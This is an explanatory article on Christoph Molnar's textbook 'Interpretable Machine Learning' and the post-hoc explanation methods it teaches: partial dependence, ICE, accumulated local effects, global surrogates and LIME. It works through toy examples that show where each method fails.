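# Interpretable Machine Learning Textbooks and the Post-hoc Explanation Methods They Teach

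## What post-hoc explanation is, and how Molnar's book teaches it

Post-hoc explanation means working out why a trained machine learning model predicts what it does, without changing the model. The result may be a ranking of the inputs by importance, a curve, a heat map over a photograph, or a list of the training examples that mattered most. Researchers place the subject within interpretable machine learning or explainable AI (XAI), terms that many of them use interchangeably. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, by the statistician Christoph Molnar, covers about twenty of these methods, mostly one per chapter. Molnar reports that researchers have cited the book thousands of times and that instructors use it in their classes.

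### Models and their reasons

A trained model can be treated as a function that takes a list of features, x = (x₁, …, xₚ), such as the area and number of rooms of a flat, and returns a prediction f(x), such as the price. Training searches a large set of candidate functions for one whose predictions are close to the known answers in a data set. This search usually does not favour functions that a person can understand.

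A person can follow f if it is a formula with two terms. A neural network, however, passes the input through many layers of multiplication and non-linear transformation. Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the third edition, that a single prediction can take millions of multiplications. The network is opaque even to an engineer who can print every weight, because the weights interact in too many ways for the printout to explain why it turned down a loan.

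Molnar opens the book's *Introduction* with a story to show that the reasons behind predictions matter even when the predictions are good. Clever Hans was a horse whose owner, the teacher Wilhelm von Osten (spelled "van Osten" in the book), gave him sums in front of a crowd. When von Osten asked for 2 + 5, Hans tapped a hoof seven times. Investigators later found that Hans's success depended heavily on whether the person asking knew the answer. Hans was watching for tiny changes in posture and expression, and stopped tapping when he saw them.

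In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues gave the name "Clever Hans predictors" to machine learning models that get the right answer by relying on irrelevant cues. Molnar lists a whale detector that had learned artifacts in the audio files, an image classifier that used text printed on the images, and a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The flaw did not lower the test set score in any of these cases. A classifier that looks for snow can still score well if the test photographs of wolves also have snow in them.

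### Faithfulness and plausibility

"Hans can add" was a plausible explanation of what the crowd saw, but a false account of what caused the taps. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg give the usual definitions: plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their example of the gap is a system with an extra component that has learned from human-written explanations to write a textual explanation for each decision. Its output will sound like human reasons whatever the rest of the system is doing. An explanation that looks wrong at least prompts someone to check it, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case of all when explanations have legal consequences.

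A toy example makes the distinction exact. Suppose a data set holds four flats:

| Flat | Area (m²) | Rooms | Price (thousand euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 2 | 200 |
| 3 | 75 | 3 | 300 |
| 4 | 100 | 4 | 400 |

Model A computes 4 × area, model B computes 100 × rooms, and both fit the data perfectly. "Flat 4 is expensive because it is large" is a plausible explanation of either model's prediction, but it is faithful only to model A. Telling the models apart by their predictions requires an input that doesn't have the 25 m² per room found in the data. For a single room of 100 m², model A predicts 400 and model B predicts 100. Similarly, a questioner who does not know the answer can test whether Hans is calculating or responding to the questioner's cues.

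Textbooks often use a weaker notion, fidelity. In *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Molnar defines it as how well an explanation approximates the black box model's prediction, and he calls an explanation with low fidelity useless. He is right, but an explanation with high fidelity can still be wrong. If an analyst used model B to explain model A, its fidelity on the four flats would be perfect, but it would name the wrong feature.

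Measuring faithfulness is hard because real data have no ground truth for explanations. Molnar says so in a chapter that he tells most readers they may skip. He reports three levels of evaluation from Doshi-Velez and Kim: experts use the explanations in a real task, laypeople judge them in a simplified one, or a proxy such as the depth of a decision tree replaces human judgement. An experiment in which laypeople pick the explanation they like best measures plausibility. Researchers who try to measure faithfulness directly also rely on proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models, and it calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

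In *Human-friendly Explanations*, a section of the second edition, Molnar draws on the computer scientist Tim Miller's survey of social-science research on explanation and recommends giving people one to three reasons, "even if the world is more complex". But he finds it disturbing that people care more about selectivity than about truthfulness. He makes an exception for anyone who is debugging a model or is legally required to list every factor, because they need a complete causal attribution. That exception surely also covers someone auditing a model for hidden flaws.

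### How textbooks sort the methods

The broadest division is between models that are interpretable by design and post-hoc methods. Designers make a model interpretable by restricting the training algorithm to functions that people can read, such as short decision trees or linear formulas with few terms. Molnar would call only the simplest of these "entirely interpretable", if he used the phrase at all. A reader can interpret each coefficient in a linear model that has hundreds of them, but can hardly hold the whole model in mind.

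Post-hoc methods are either model-agnostic or model-specific. Model-agnostic methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any model. Model-specific methods also use internals such as weights or gradients. Both kinds can be local, explaining one prediction, or global, describing average behaviour over a data set.

| Family | A question it answers | Examples in Molnar's third edition |
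|---|---|---|
| Interpretable by design | What does the formula say? | Linear and logistic regression, decision trees, decision rules |
| Model-agnostic, local | Why this price for this flat? | Ceteris paribus plots, LIME, counterfactual explanations, Shapley values, SHAP |
| Model-agnostic, global | How does area affect price on average? | Partial dependence, accumulated local effects, permutation importance, surrogate models |
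| Specific to neural networks | Which pixels or concepts mattered? | Learned features, saliency maps, concept detection, influential instances |

Model-agnostic methods share a recipe that Molnar and his co-workers call SIPA: sample data, intervene on them, get predictions, aggregate. In permutation feature importance, the intervention is to shuffle one feature. With the four flats as the sample, we can shuffle the areas by swapping flat 1 with flat 2 and flat 3 with flat 4. Model A now predicts 200, 100, 400 and 300, so each prediction is off by 100 and the mean absolute error rises from 0 to 100. That rise is the importance of area for model A. Model B never uses area, so its error stays at 0 and the importance of area is 0. The method distinguishes the two models, but shuffling creates flats that were not in the sample, such as one with one room and 50 m². Many of the methods have trouble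 when features are correlated, as area and number of rooms are here.

Local methods can be even simpler. A ceteris paribus plot changes one feature of one case and keeps the rest fixed. If the area of flat 3 increases from 75 to 100 m², model A's prediction rises from 300 to 400, while model B's does not change. Molnar thinks the plot is suitable for justifying a decision because it shows only raw predictions. He is more cautious about LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. He writes that both are "a kind of 'model'" on top of the model, and so may not be suitable for high-stakes justification.

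He cites Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) for that caution, but Rudin goes much further. She argues that explaining black boxes in medicine or criminal justice is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that people should build interpretable models instead. A model that Caruana and colleagues studied in 2015 supports her view. It had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Asthma is in fact a risk factor, but hospitals had treated those patients earlier and more aggressively, and the model had no features describing the treatment. The researchers caught the error only because they could read the model.

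Molnar's answer is partly practical. A team that separates the explanation from the model can change either one without changing the other, and the more complex model may predict better. He also points to the Rashomon effect, in which several models perform equally well but have different interpretations. Models A and B are both readable, but reading them does not reveal whether buyers pay for space or for rooms. So designing a model to be interpretable can make its explanation faithful to the model, as Rudin wants, but does not by itself show what is true of the world.

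None of these distinctions is sharp. For a linear model, one can multiply a feature's value by its coefficient and subtract the average of that product over the data. For flat 4 under model A, this gives 4 × 100 − 4 × 62.5 = 150. This number comes from reading a coefficient, but it is also the Shapley value, which is normally a model-agnostic quantity. For scope, the lecture slides *Dimensions of Interpretability*, from a course in Munich, add "regional" explanations between local and global ones. In their example, one averaged curve hides the difference between working days, which have morning and evening peaks, and other days, which have a late-morning leisure peak.

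### The book

Molnar recalls on his website's *Books* page that he began the book as a side project in 2017, when he worked four days a week as a statistician in clinical research and spent the fifth on things that interested him. In the second edition's *Preface by the Author*, he writes that he looked for a good overview of interpretability and found only research papers and a few blog posts, so he wrote the book he had wanted to read. A few months after starting it, he began a doctorate on the same subject at LMU Munich, and he submitted his dissertation, *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning*, in February 2022. The focus in that title helps explain why the book has fifteen chapters on model-agnostic methods and five on neural networks.

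The first full version came out in February 2019, and the second edition, with new chapters on SHAP and on visualising what networks learn, followed in March 2022. Molnar published the third edition on 13 March 2025. He had nearly abandoned it, judging by the title of a January 2025 post in his newsletter, *Mindful Modeler*: "Why I almost stopped working on Interpretable Machine Learning". The web version is free under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-SA 4.0), which lets anyone share and adapt the text non-commercially with credit and under the same terms. The e-book, *Interpretable Machine Learning (Third Edition)*, is 364 pages long, according to its sales page.

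After introductory chapters on concepts, the book follows the taxonomy, with parts on interpretable models, local model-agnostic methods, global model-agnostic methods, and neural networks. It ends with an outlook and a glossary. Molnar intends it as a reference work and advises newcomers to read only the opening chapters in order.

Nearly every method chapter has the same structure. It begins with a one-paragraph summary and an intuitive explanation without mathematics, then covers the theory with its formulas and algorithms, an application to real data, the method's strengths and limitations, and the available software. Molnar says that the book "is not an advertisement for the methods". The limitations sections give him room to support that claim, but readers have to judge each one separately.

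The third edition adds two method chapters, one on ceteris paribus plots and one on leave-one-feature-out importance (LOFO). To compute LOFO, the analyst removes a feature, retrains the model and measures how much the error grows. LOFO fits awkwardly among post-hoc methods because retraining produces a different model. If the analyst removes area from the data on the four flats, a sensible learner will use the number of rooms instead, with no loss of accuracy. The LOFO importance of area is then 0, whereas its permutation importance for model A was 100. Both numbers are correct, because permutation measures how much model A relies on area, while LOFO measures how much the error grows when the learner has to train without it.

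The two new introductory chapters are *Methods Overview*, which presents the taxonomy, and *Goals of Interpretability*, which gives three reasons for wanting an explanation: to improve a model, justify it, or discover something. Molnar's example of improvement comes from a competition to forecast water supply. Feature importance showed that mountain snow mattered most, so he looked for better snow data, and his forecasts improved. He admits in a footnote that researchers who propose methods rarely say what goal the methods serve, and that his own book had not covered the subject before.

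He also added boxes with tips and warnings, and examined correlations in the example data more closely. He replaced an older cancer data set with the Palmer penguins data. He had coded the outcome in the cancer data the wrong way round, so every interpretation of it was reversed, which shows that an explanation can read well and still be wrong.

In this edition, Molnar chooses "established methods and basic concepts" over the newest ones, and calls trying to keep up with research "madness and simply impossible." He argues that someone who has learned the basics can evaluate a new paper alone. This seems fair for papers about model-agnostic methods, but it is much less clear whether it holds for research on the insides of neural networks.

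### The question post-hoc methods leave open

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out the algorithm a network runs by studying its weights and its activations, the numbers its internal layers compute for a given input. Kowalska (2025) describes it as reverse engineering. In *Zoom In* (2020), an early statement of the programme, Olah and colleagues proposed claims they labelled speculative, including that the basic units of a network are features. Here "features" means directions in a layer (linear combinations of its neurons), not input columns. Connections between features form circuits. For example, in an image network, detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars.

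The textbook methods mostly identify which inputs, concepts or training examples made a difference to the output, while mechanistic interpretability looks for the steps the network took from input to output. Two networks could both return exactly 4 × area, one by doubling twice and the other by adding the area to itself three times. Every model-agnostic method must treat them alike because, as Molnar notes in the second edition's *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, such methods by definition have no access to weights or structure. The steps matter most when nobody can test every input. For example, Models A and B agree on all the data, so telling them apart by their outputs required an invented flat, although their coefficients show the difference directly.

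In the textbook's taxonomy, mechanistic interpretability is itself post-hoc and model-specific. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites Molnar's taxonomy as one of those it starts from. The field is not yet a finished alternative, since its methods still need conceptual and practical improvement, as Sharkey and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

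Molnar comes closest to mechanistic interpretability in *Learned Features*, a chapter on finding the input that most strongly activates a given neuron. His *References* run to 2024 and include a recent impossibility theorem about feature attribution, but the newest work by Olah is from 2018. The list has nothing on circuits in transformers, the networks behind current language models. It also omits two of the field's standard tools, activation patching and sparse autoencoders. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run to measure its effect, and sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as sums of a few directions.

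A student who wants to work on AI safety will therefore want to know whether a book like this one teaches when its methods fail, and whether it prepares readers to work on the internals of neural networks.

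## Partial dependence, accumulated local effects and global surrogate models

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature changes. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced it in 2001. Its two main weaknesses are well documented, so it is a fair first test of how textbooks cover the ways a method can fail.

To draw the plot for the area of a flat, an analyst sets every flat in the data to 25 m², leaves the other features alone, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for 50 m², 75 m² and so on gives the points of the curve. If cᵢ stands for the other features of row i, the height of the curve at a value v is

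PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, cᵢ).

In *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, Molnar draws partial dependence curves for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts daily bike rentals. Predicted rentals rise with temperature up to about 20 °C, flatten, and drop slightly near 30 °C. Molnar says lay people usually understand the idea quickly. The curves show how changing a feature affects the model's predictions, but the same effect may not hold for actual rentals. For example, predicted rentals do not fall as wind speed goes from 25 to 35 km/h, which Molnar attributes to a lack of training data for windy days.

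### What the average hides

Suppose a model computes f = x₁ · x₂, where x₁ is uniform on [0, 1] and x₂ is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Setting x₁ to v in every row gives a prediction of v for half the rows and −v for the other half. These average to 0, so the partial dependence of x₁ is 0 everywhere, even though moving x₁ from 0 to 1 changes every prediction by 1, up or down.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed leaving out the averaging. Their individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot draws one curve for each row,

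ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, cᵢ),

which is the ceteris paribus curve of that row. The partial dependence curve is the mean of all of them. In the example, half the ICE curves climb with slope 1 and the other half fall with slope −1.

The same thing happened with real data from a depression trial, in which 156 patients had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a model to predict each patient's score on a standard depression scale after 15 weeks. The partial dependence on treatment was flat, as if the choice made no difference. But for individual patients, the model predicted that switching treatment would change the score by −3 to +3 points, a range that matters clinically. Colouring the curves by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results from cognitive therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

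ICE curves often start at different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. A centred ICE plot subtracts each curve's value at a chosen reference point. If the feature does not interact with any other, the centred curves all coincide. If they spread out, there is an interaction, but the plot does not show which other feature is involved, so the analyst has to guess one and colour the curves by it. Regional plots automate the search for that feature. Herbinger, in a dissertation at LMU Munich, uses recursive partitioning to find regions of the data in which the individual effects are similar. For the model x₁ · x₂, this would give one rising curve for the rows with x₂ = +1 and one falling curve for the rest.

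Treating a flat curve as evidence that a feature is unimportant is especially risky. One published importance measure scores a feature by how much its partial dependence curve varies, so x₁ would score 0 here. Yet if the model's predictions are exactly right, shuffling x₁ raises the mean absolute error from 0 to 1/3. Molnar warns about this case. *Black-box Model Interpretation* (Silva, 2025) is a set of lecture slides for a New York University course. In it, Silva interprets a flat line as "Feature is globally unimportant" and only later lists hidden heterogeneous effects among the drawbacks.

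### Inputs that never occur

ICE plots don't fix the second weakness, because they use the same artificial rows. Combining each value v with the other features of every row can produce very odd cases. Molnar's example is a person who is 2 m tall and weighs less than 50 kg. *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles*, a chapter of the textbook *Explanatory Model Analysis*, uses the example of a 20 m² flat with 5 rooms. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, part of the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, calls such cases "absurd data points".

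The main problem is that some combinations of feature values are missing from the training data, not that some are absurd. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, points out that even a meaningful combination can be missing. Training then does not constrain the model's prediction for it, and flexible models such as forests often predict badly in such cases.

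An extreme example shows the effect on the plot. Suppose the features x₁ and x₂ are always equal and uniformly distributed on [0, 1]. The model computes x₁ + x₂, plus a penalty of 10 wherever the two features differ by more than 0.5. The penalty never applies to a real row. But to compute the partial dependence at x₁ = 0, the analyst pairs 0 with every value of x₂, and the penalty applies to the half of those pairs where x₂ is above 0.5. The average is 0 + 0.5 + 10 × ½ = 5.5. At x₁ = 0.5, no pair differs by more than 0.5, so the average is 1.0. At x₁ = 1, the penalty again applies to half the pairs, and the average is 6.5. The plot is a steep V, while the model's predictions for real rows rise steadily from 0 to 2.

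Ordinary fitted models can also predict badly where there are no training data. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) simulated 200 points close to the line x₂ = x₁, with the outcome x₁ + x₂², and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The partial dependence of x₁ was much too high at small values, because the tree substantially overestimated the outcome in a corner of the feature space without data. Grömping fitted two random forests to data with a correlation of −0.9 between the features. Both explained 95.3% of the variance in the training data, so an analyst with only those data could not have told which forest was more accurate in the empty corners. On a grid covering the whole feature space, their mean squared errors were 336 and 133.

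The V is faithful to the model, which does return 11 for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) call such methods "true to the model but not true to the data" in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. Inputs like this one are useful for checking how a model would treat unusual future cases, but the averaged curve shows this poorly because it mixes unusual inputs with ordinary ones.

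Goldstein and colleagues suggest marking each ICE curve with a dot at the row's observed feature value. Stretches of curve far from any dot are extrapolation. In their data on Portuguese white wines, a neural network's predicted quality for many low-alcohol wines fell as pH increased, then began to rise. The rising part had no dots, so it did not reflect any wine in the data.

Any method that uses marginal sampling, not just these plots, can create unrealistic rows because it fills in a feature without regard to the others. Conditional sampling respects the dependence between features, but it changes what the method measures. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that the two approaches often give drastically different importance scores when features are highly correlated, and that both have serious shortcomings.

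### Accumulated local effects

One fix is to average the predictions only over rows whose x₁ is already close to v, which produces what Apley calls an M plot. In the penalty example, the M plot is 2v, a line of slope 2, although x₁ contributes only 1 per unit. The slope is too steep because it includes the effect of x₂, which rises with x₁. An M plot can even show an effect for a feature the model never uses.

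Apley's alternative, the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves:

1. Divide the range of the feature into K intervals with edges z₀, z₁, …, z_K, usually so that each holds about the same number of rows.
2. For each row in an interval, predict once with the feature at the upper edge and once with it at the lower edge, keeping the other features fixed, and subtract.
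3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

With nₖ rows in interval k, the height of the curve at the upper edge of interval m is

ALE(zₘ) = Σₖ₌₁ᵐ (1/nₖ) Σ_{i in interval k} [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)] − constant.

For a smooth model and very narrow intervals, calculating accumulated local effects amounts to averaging the slope ∂f/∂x₁ over the rows at each value of x₁, then integrating those averages over x₁.

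With five equal intervals in the penalty example, both edges of a row's interval are always within 0.2 of that row's x₂, so the penalty never applies. The subtraction cancels x₂, and each interval adds 0.2, which gives a line of slope 1, the correct contribution of x₁ on real data.

| x₁ | Partial dependence | M plot | ALE, narrow intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
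| 1 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

ALE is also faster than partial dependence. It needs two predictions per row regardless of the number of intervals, whereas partial dependence needs one per row for every point on the curve. On census data for 30,162 people, Apley's ALE plots took about 9 seconds each and the partial dependence plots about 9 minutes. The two kinds of plot were nearly identical, so correlated features do not always distort partial dependence.

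### Where ALE goes wrong

Like partial dependence, ALE is an average and can hide opposite effects. For the model x₁ · x₂ with x₂ equally often +1 and −1, the differences in every interval cancel, so both the ALE and partial dependence curves are flat.

A subtler problem is that when features both interact and correlate, an ALE curve can have a shape that no ICE curve has. Apley gives the example f = x₁ · x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The partial dependence of x₁ is 0, and its ALE curve is ρ(v² − 1)/2 (Apley's text omits the division by 2), which is U-shaped when ρ is positive. Yet every ICE curve for this model is a straight line. The U arises because ALE joins slopes from different rows. Rows with a low x₁ tend to have a negative x₂, and so a falling line, while rows with a high x₁ tend to have a positive x₂, and so a rising line.

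Grömping makes this the main criticism of ALE, using the model 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂ with feature means of 10 for x₁ and 50 for x₂. The partial dependence of x₂ has slope 0.5 whatever the correlation between the features. For the same model, the slope of the ALE curve at x₂ = 40 is 0.14 if the correlation is 0.9 and 0.86 if it is −0.9. Grömping concludes that ALE plots are "defective".

Apley had anticipated the objection and replied that a curved line may be more revealing than a flat one, and that nobody should read single-feature effects in isolation when interactions are strong. Grömping answers that the same reasoning would justify the M plot. Grömping has the better argument about what the curve means. ALE correctly gives the average response to a small change among rows near a given value. But when features are correlated and interact, the difference in height between x₂ = 40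 and x₂ = 60 need not be the effect of moving any row, or even the average row, from one value to the other.

In practice the case is less clear, because partial dependence also needs a model that extrapolates well. For the worse of Grömping's two forests, the partial dependence curve was almost flat, while the ALE curve roughly recovered the slope of the data-generating process in the centre of the data.

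### Which plot the textbooks recommend

Most of the teaching material favours ALE. Grömping quotes the 2019 edition of Molnar's book as preferring it "in most situations", since features are usually correlated to some extent. The book's current partial dependence chapter recommends ALE less strongly. It warns about correlated features and offers ALE as one solution, and it suggests ICE curves and regional plots for hidden interactions. Packt's handbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) plots* describes them as like partial dependence plots "except they are unbiased and much faster". *Feature Effects*, an overview page from an LMU Munich course, says ALE handles extrapolation, correlation and omitted-variable bias. Molnar, König and colleagues, however, mention its non-intuitive results for simple linear models with interactions.

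ALE is faster to compute than partial dependence and extrapolates much less. The claim that it is "unbiased" is a weak reason to choose it, because in Apley's paper the term mainly means that ALE recovers each feature's contribution when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, and Apley notes that partial dependence does this too.

Grömping recommends showing partial dependence with ICE curves and dots for the actual rows. If features correlate strongly, the analyst can also split the data by the correlated feature and draw each group's curve only over the range that group covers. This seems the safest default for a small number of features, because it keeps the evidence for both weaknesses visible. Adding an ALE plot takes little extra work. If it agrees with the partial dependence plot, as in the census data, the choice between them hardly matters. If they disagree, the analyst should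 plot the correlated features jointly before describing either feature's effect.

### Global surrogates

A global surrogate explains a black box with a readable model instead of a single curve. The analyst chooses a set of inputs, records the black box's predictions, and trains a simple model, often a shallow decision tree or a linear formula, on those predictions instead of the true outcomes. Politecnico di Torino's *Lab 2 — Global Post-hoc Explainability* (2026) teaches the method alongside permutation importance and partial dependence, using Titanic passenger data.

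The usual measure of fidelity is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the mean of the black box's predictions. A value of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every prediction, and 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the mean. There is no agreed threshold for a good enough fit.

The type of surrogate limits what an analyst can find. For the model x₁ · x₂ with x₂ equally often +1 and −1, the best linear surrogate is 0.5x₂, which has an R² of 0.75 and gives x₁ a coefficient of zero. A four-leaf tree that splits first on x₂ and then on x₁ at 0.5 has an R² of 0.94 and shows that the prediction rises with x₁ when x₂ is +1 and falls when x₂ is −1.

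Even a perfect R² does not prove that the surrogate and the black box compute their predictions in the same way. Model B, for example, matched model A on all four flats while using a different feature. In the penalty example, 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ all have an R² of 1 on the real data, but none of them contains the penalty. For the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 they predict 0, 2 and 1, while the black box predicts 11. Fitting the surrogate to rows with independently drawn features could expose the penalty, but the surrogate would then explain behaviour on inputs that do not occur.

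A high R² can also hide a serious difference between the surrogate and the model on real data. For example, a lender's model might score applicants as 10x, where x is uniform on [0, 1], but give a score of 0 to everyone from one small district. If the district accounts for 1% of applicants and is unrelated to x, the surrogate 10x has an R² of about 0.96. Yet it is wrong about almost every applicant from the district, and it omits the rule an auditor would most want to know about. R² averages over all rows, so the analyst should also look at where the largest errors fall.

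Fitting the surrogate mainly to inputs near one applicant would make it a local surrogate, the idea behind LIME. For an applicant from the district, it could capture the rule that the global formula missed, provided the nearby inputs included people from outside the district.

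## LIME: explaining one prediction with a local linear model

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a small linear model to a black box's behaviour around one input. The coefficients of that local surrogate are the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method and stated its aim as a trade-off:

explanation(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

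Here f is the black box and G is a set of readable models, usually linear ones. The penalty Ω grows with complexity, for example with the number of non-zero coefficients. The loss L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Each z is an artificial variation of x, and z′ is a simple description of it, such as a list of the words it contains. D is a distance, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight πₓ falls as z moves away from x. In practice, the user fixes the number of features K, and the software minimises only L:

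1. Create many variations of x.
2. Get the black box's prediction for each one.
3. Weight each variation by its closeness to x.
4. Select K features, often with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero.
5. Fit a weighted linear model to the predictions, using only those features.

The main difference between text, images and tables lies in the first step.

### Text and images

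For text, LIME creates variations of the original by deleting words at random. In the *LIME* chapter of *Interpretable Machine Learning* (third edition), Molnar uses it to explain why a deep decision tree classified the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" as spam. Each variation's weight is the share of the comment's seven tokens that it keeps.

| Variation | Probability of spam | Weight |
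|---|---|---|
| For Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The probability is 0.99 with "channel!" and 0.17 without it, so the linear model needs only that word. Molnar reports a coefficient of 6.18 for "channel!" and 0 for the other words he lists. The 6.18 is too large to be a change in probability, so it is presumably in log-odds, where an exact fit would also give 6.18.

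For the harmless comment "PSY is a good guy", every coefficient is 0 because the predicted class stays the same whichever word LIME deletes. LIME never adds words, so it cannot show that "channel!" would have made a difference.

For images, LIME divides the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour, and replaces random ones with a baseline colour such as grey. To test whether these explanations expose a bad model, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

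The same paper has a more direct test of faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any product review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful on text, where a word is either present or absent.

### Tables

A feature such as area has no obvious "off" setting, so LIME has to generate values for it. Molnar describes a version that draws each feature from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation, so the samples gather around the centre of the data instead of around x. He calls this problematic but notes that it raises the chance that some samples' predictions differ from the prediction for x, which gives LIME a difference to learn from. This version also uses marginal sampling, which draws each feature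 separately, so it can create the same unrealistic rows as a partial dependence plot.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed LIME's default Python code mathematically in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The code cuts each feature into four bins at the quartiles and creates 5,000 samples, picking a random bin for each feature and then a value inside it. For each feature, the linear model receives only a yes or no for whether the sampled value is in the same bin as x. A coefficient therefore describes the effect of, say, having an area between 50 and 75 m².

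Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for a linear black box, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones and unused features get 0. The constant of proportionality is the feature's average in the input's bin minus its average over the other bins, so it depends on how the bins are chosen. Suppose a feature is uniform between −10 and 10, the model computes 3x, and the input is x = 1. With four bins, the input's bin has an average of 2.5 and the others average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3 × 3.33 = 10. With five bins, the input falls in the middle one and both averages are 0, so the coefficient is 0. In an experiment with ten features, switching from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to 0.

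### How wide is the neighbourhood?

LIME's default kernel width for tabular data is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar considers the choice of neighbourhood the biggest problem with LIME and asks "where does the 0.75 even come from?" He also doubts that distances along different features are comparable.

The default width is very large. In the binned version, a sample that falls in a different bin from x on m features gets the weight exp(−m/(2σ²)). With the default width and any number of features, a sample that shares no bin with x still gets a weight of 0.41, while a sample that shares every bin gets 1.

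The width can even reverse the sign of an explanation. Suppose the input is 0 and the model returns −1 and 1 at x = −1 and 1, but 3 and −3 at x = −3 and 3. Give each near point the weight a and each far point the weight b. By symmetry, the best line passes through the origin, and its slope is

Σ w·x·f(x) / Σ w·x² = (2a − 18b)/(2a + 18b).

The far points pull hard on the line because each contributes 9 to the sums for every 1 from a near point. The slope changes sign at a = 9b. With the kernel exp(−D²/σ²), the results are:

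| Kernel width σ | a/b | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,981 | +0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1.9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | −0.57 | 0.33 |
| Very wide | 1 | −0.80 | 0.64 |

Both signs are valid, because predictions rise close to 0 and fall over the wider range. The effect of x "near" the input is therefore undefined until someone specifies how near. Fidelity is not enough to choose that distance, since a very narrow kernel can fit almost perfectly while describing almost nothing but the input itself.

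Changing the kernel width can also reverse the sign of LIME's slope for fitted models. In *LIME and Neighborhood*, a student chapter that Molnar supervised, Kopper used LIME to explain a random forest trained on a wave-shaped relationship. At one input, the slope was −4.5 with a kernel width of 0.08 and averaged +0.64 with a width of 2. Garreau and von Luxburg found a sign change when explaining a model of wine data and called the phenomenon worrying.

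They nevertheless find the default width satisfying, because very small widths push all coefficients towards 0 and large ones give steady values. But with a large width, the values are steady because the explanation is no longer local. As the width grows, the samples' weights become nearly equal, and each coefficient reflects the difference between the average prediction when the feature is in x's bin and the average over all samples. A partial dependence plot shows something similar, and the coefficients can hide the same things. For the earlier model x₁ · x₂, the coefficient of x₁ would be 0 for every row.

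Molnar is right to be more worried, but his remedy is weak. He advises trying different kernel widths and checking whether the explanations make sense, and admits he has nothing better to offer. An analyst who keeps the width that gives the most plausible explanation may discard one that would have revealed a flaw in the model.

### Instability

Explanations can also differ sharply between almost identical inputs. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) searched near each input for the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. In a two-feature example, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. On handwritten digits, slight noise barely changed the predicted probability but greatly changed LIME's explanations.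 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that explanations meant to help people understand both a model and the phenomenon it predicts may need to be more stable than the model. For debugging, however, they think an explanation can reasonably include unstable influences on the prediction. If a model behaves differently at two nearby inputs, faithful explanations should differ too.

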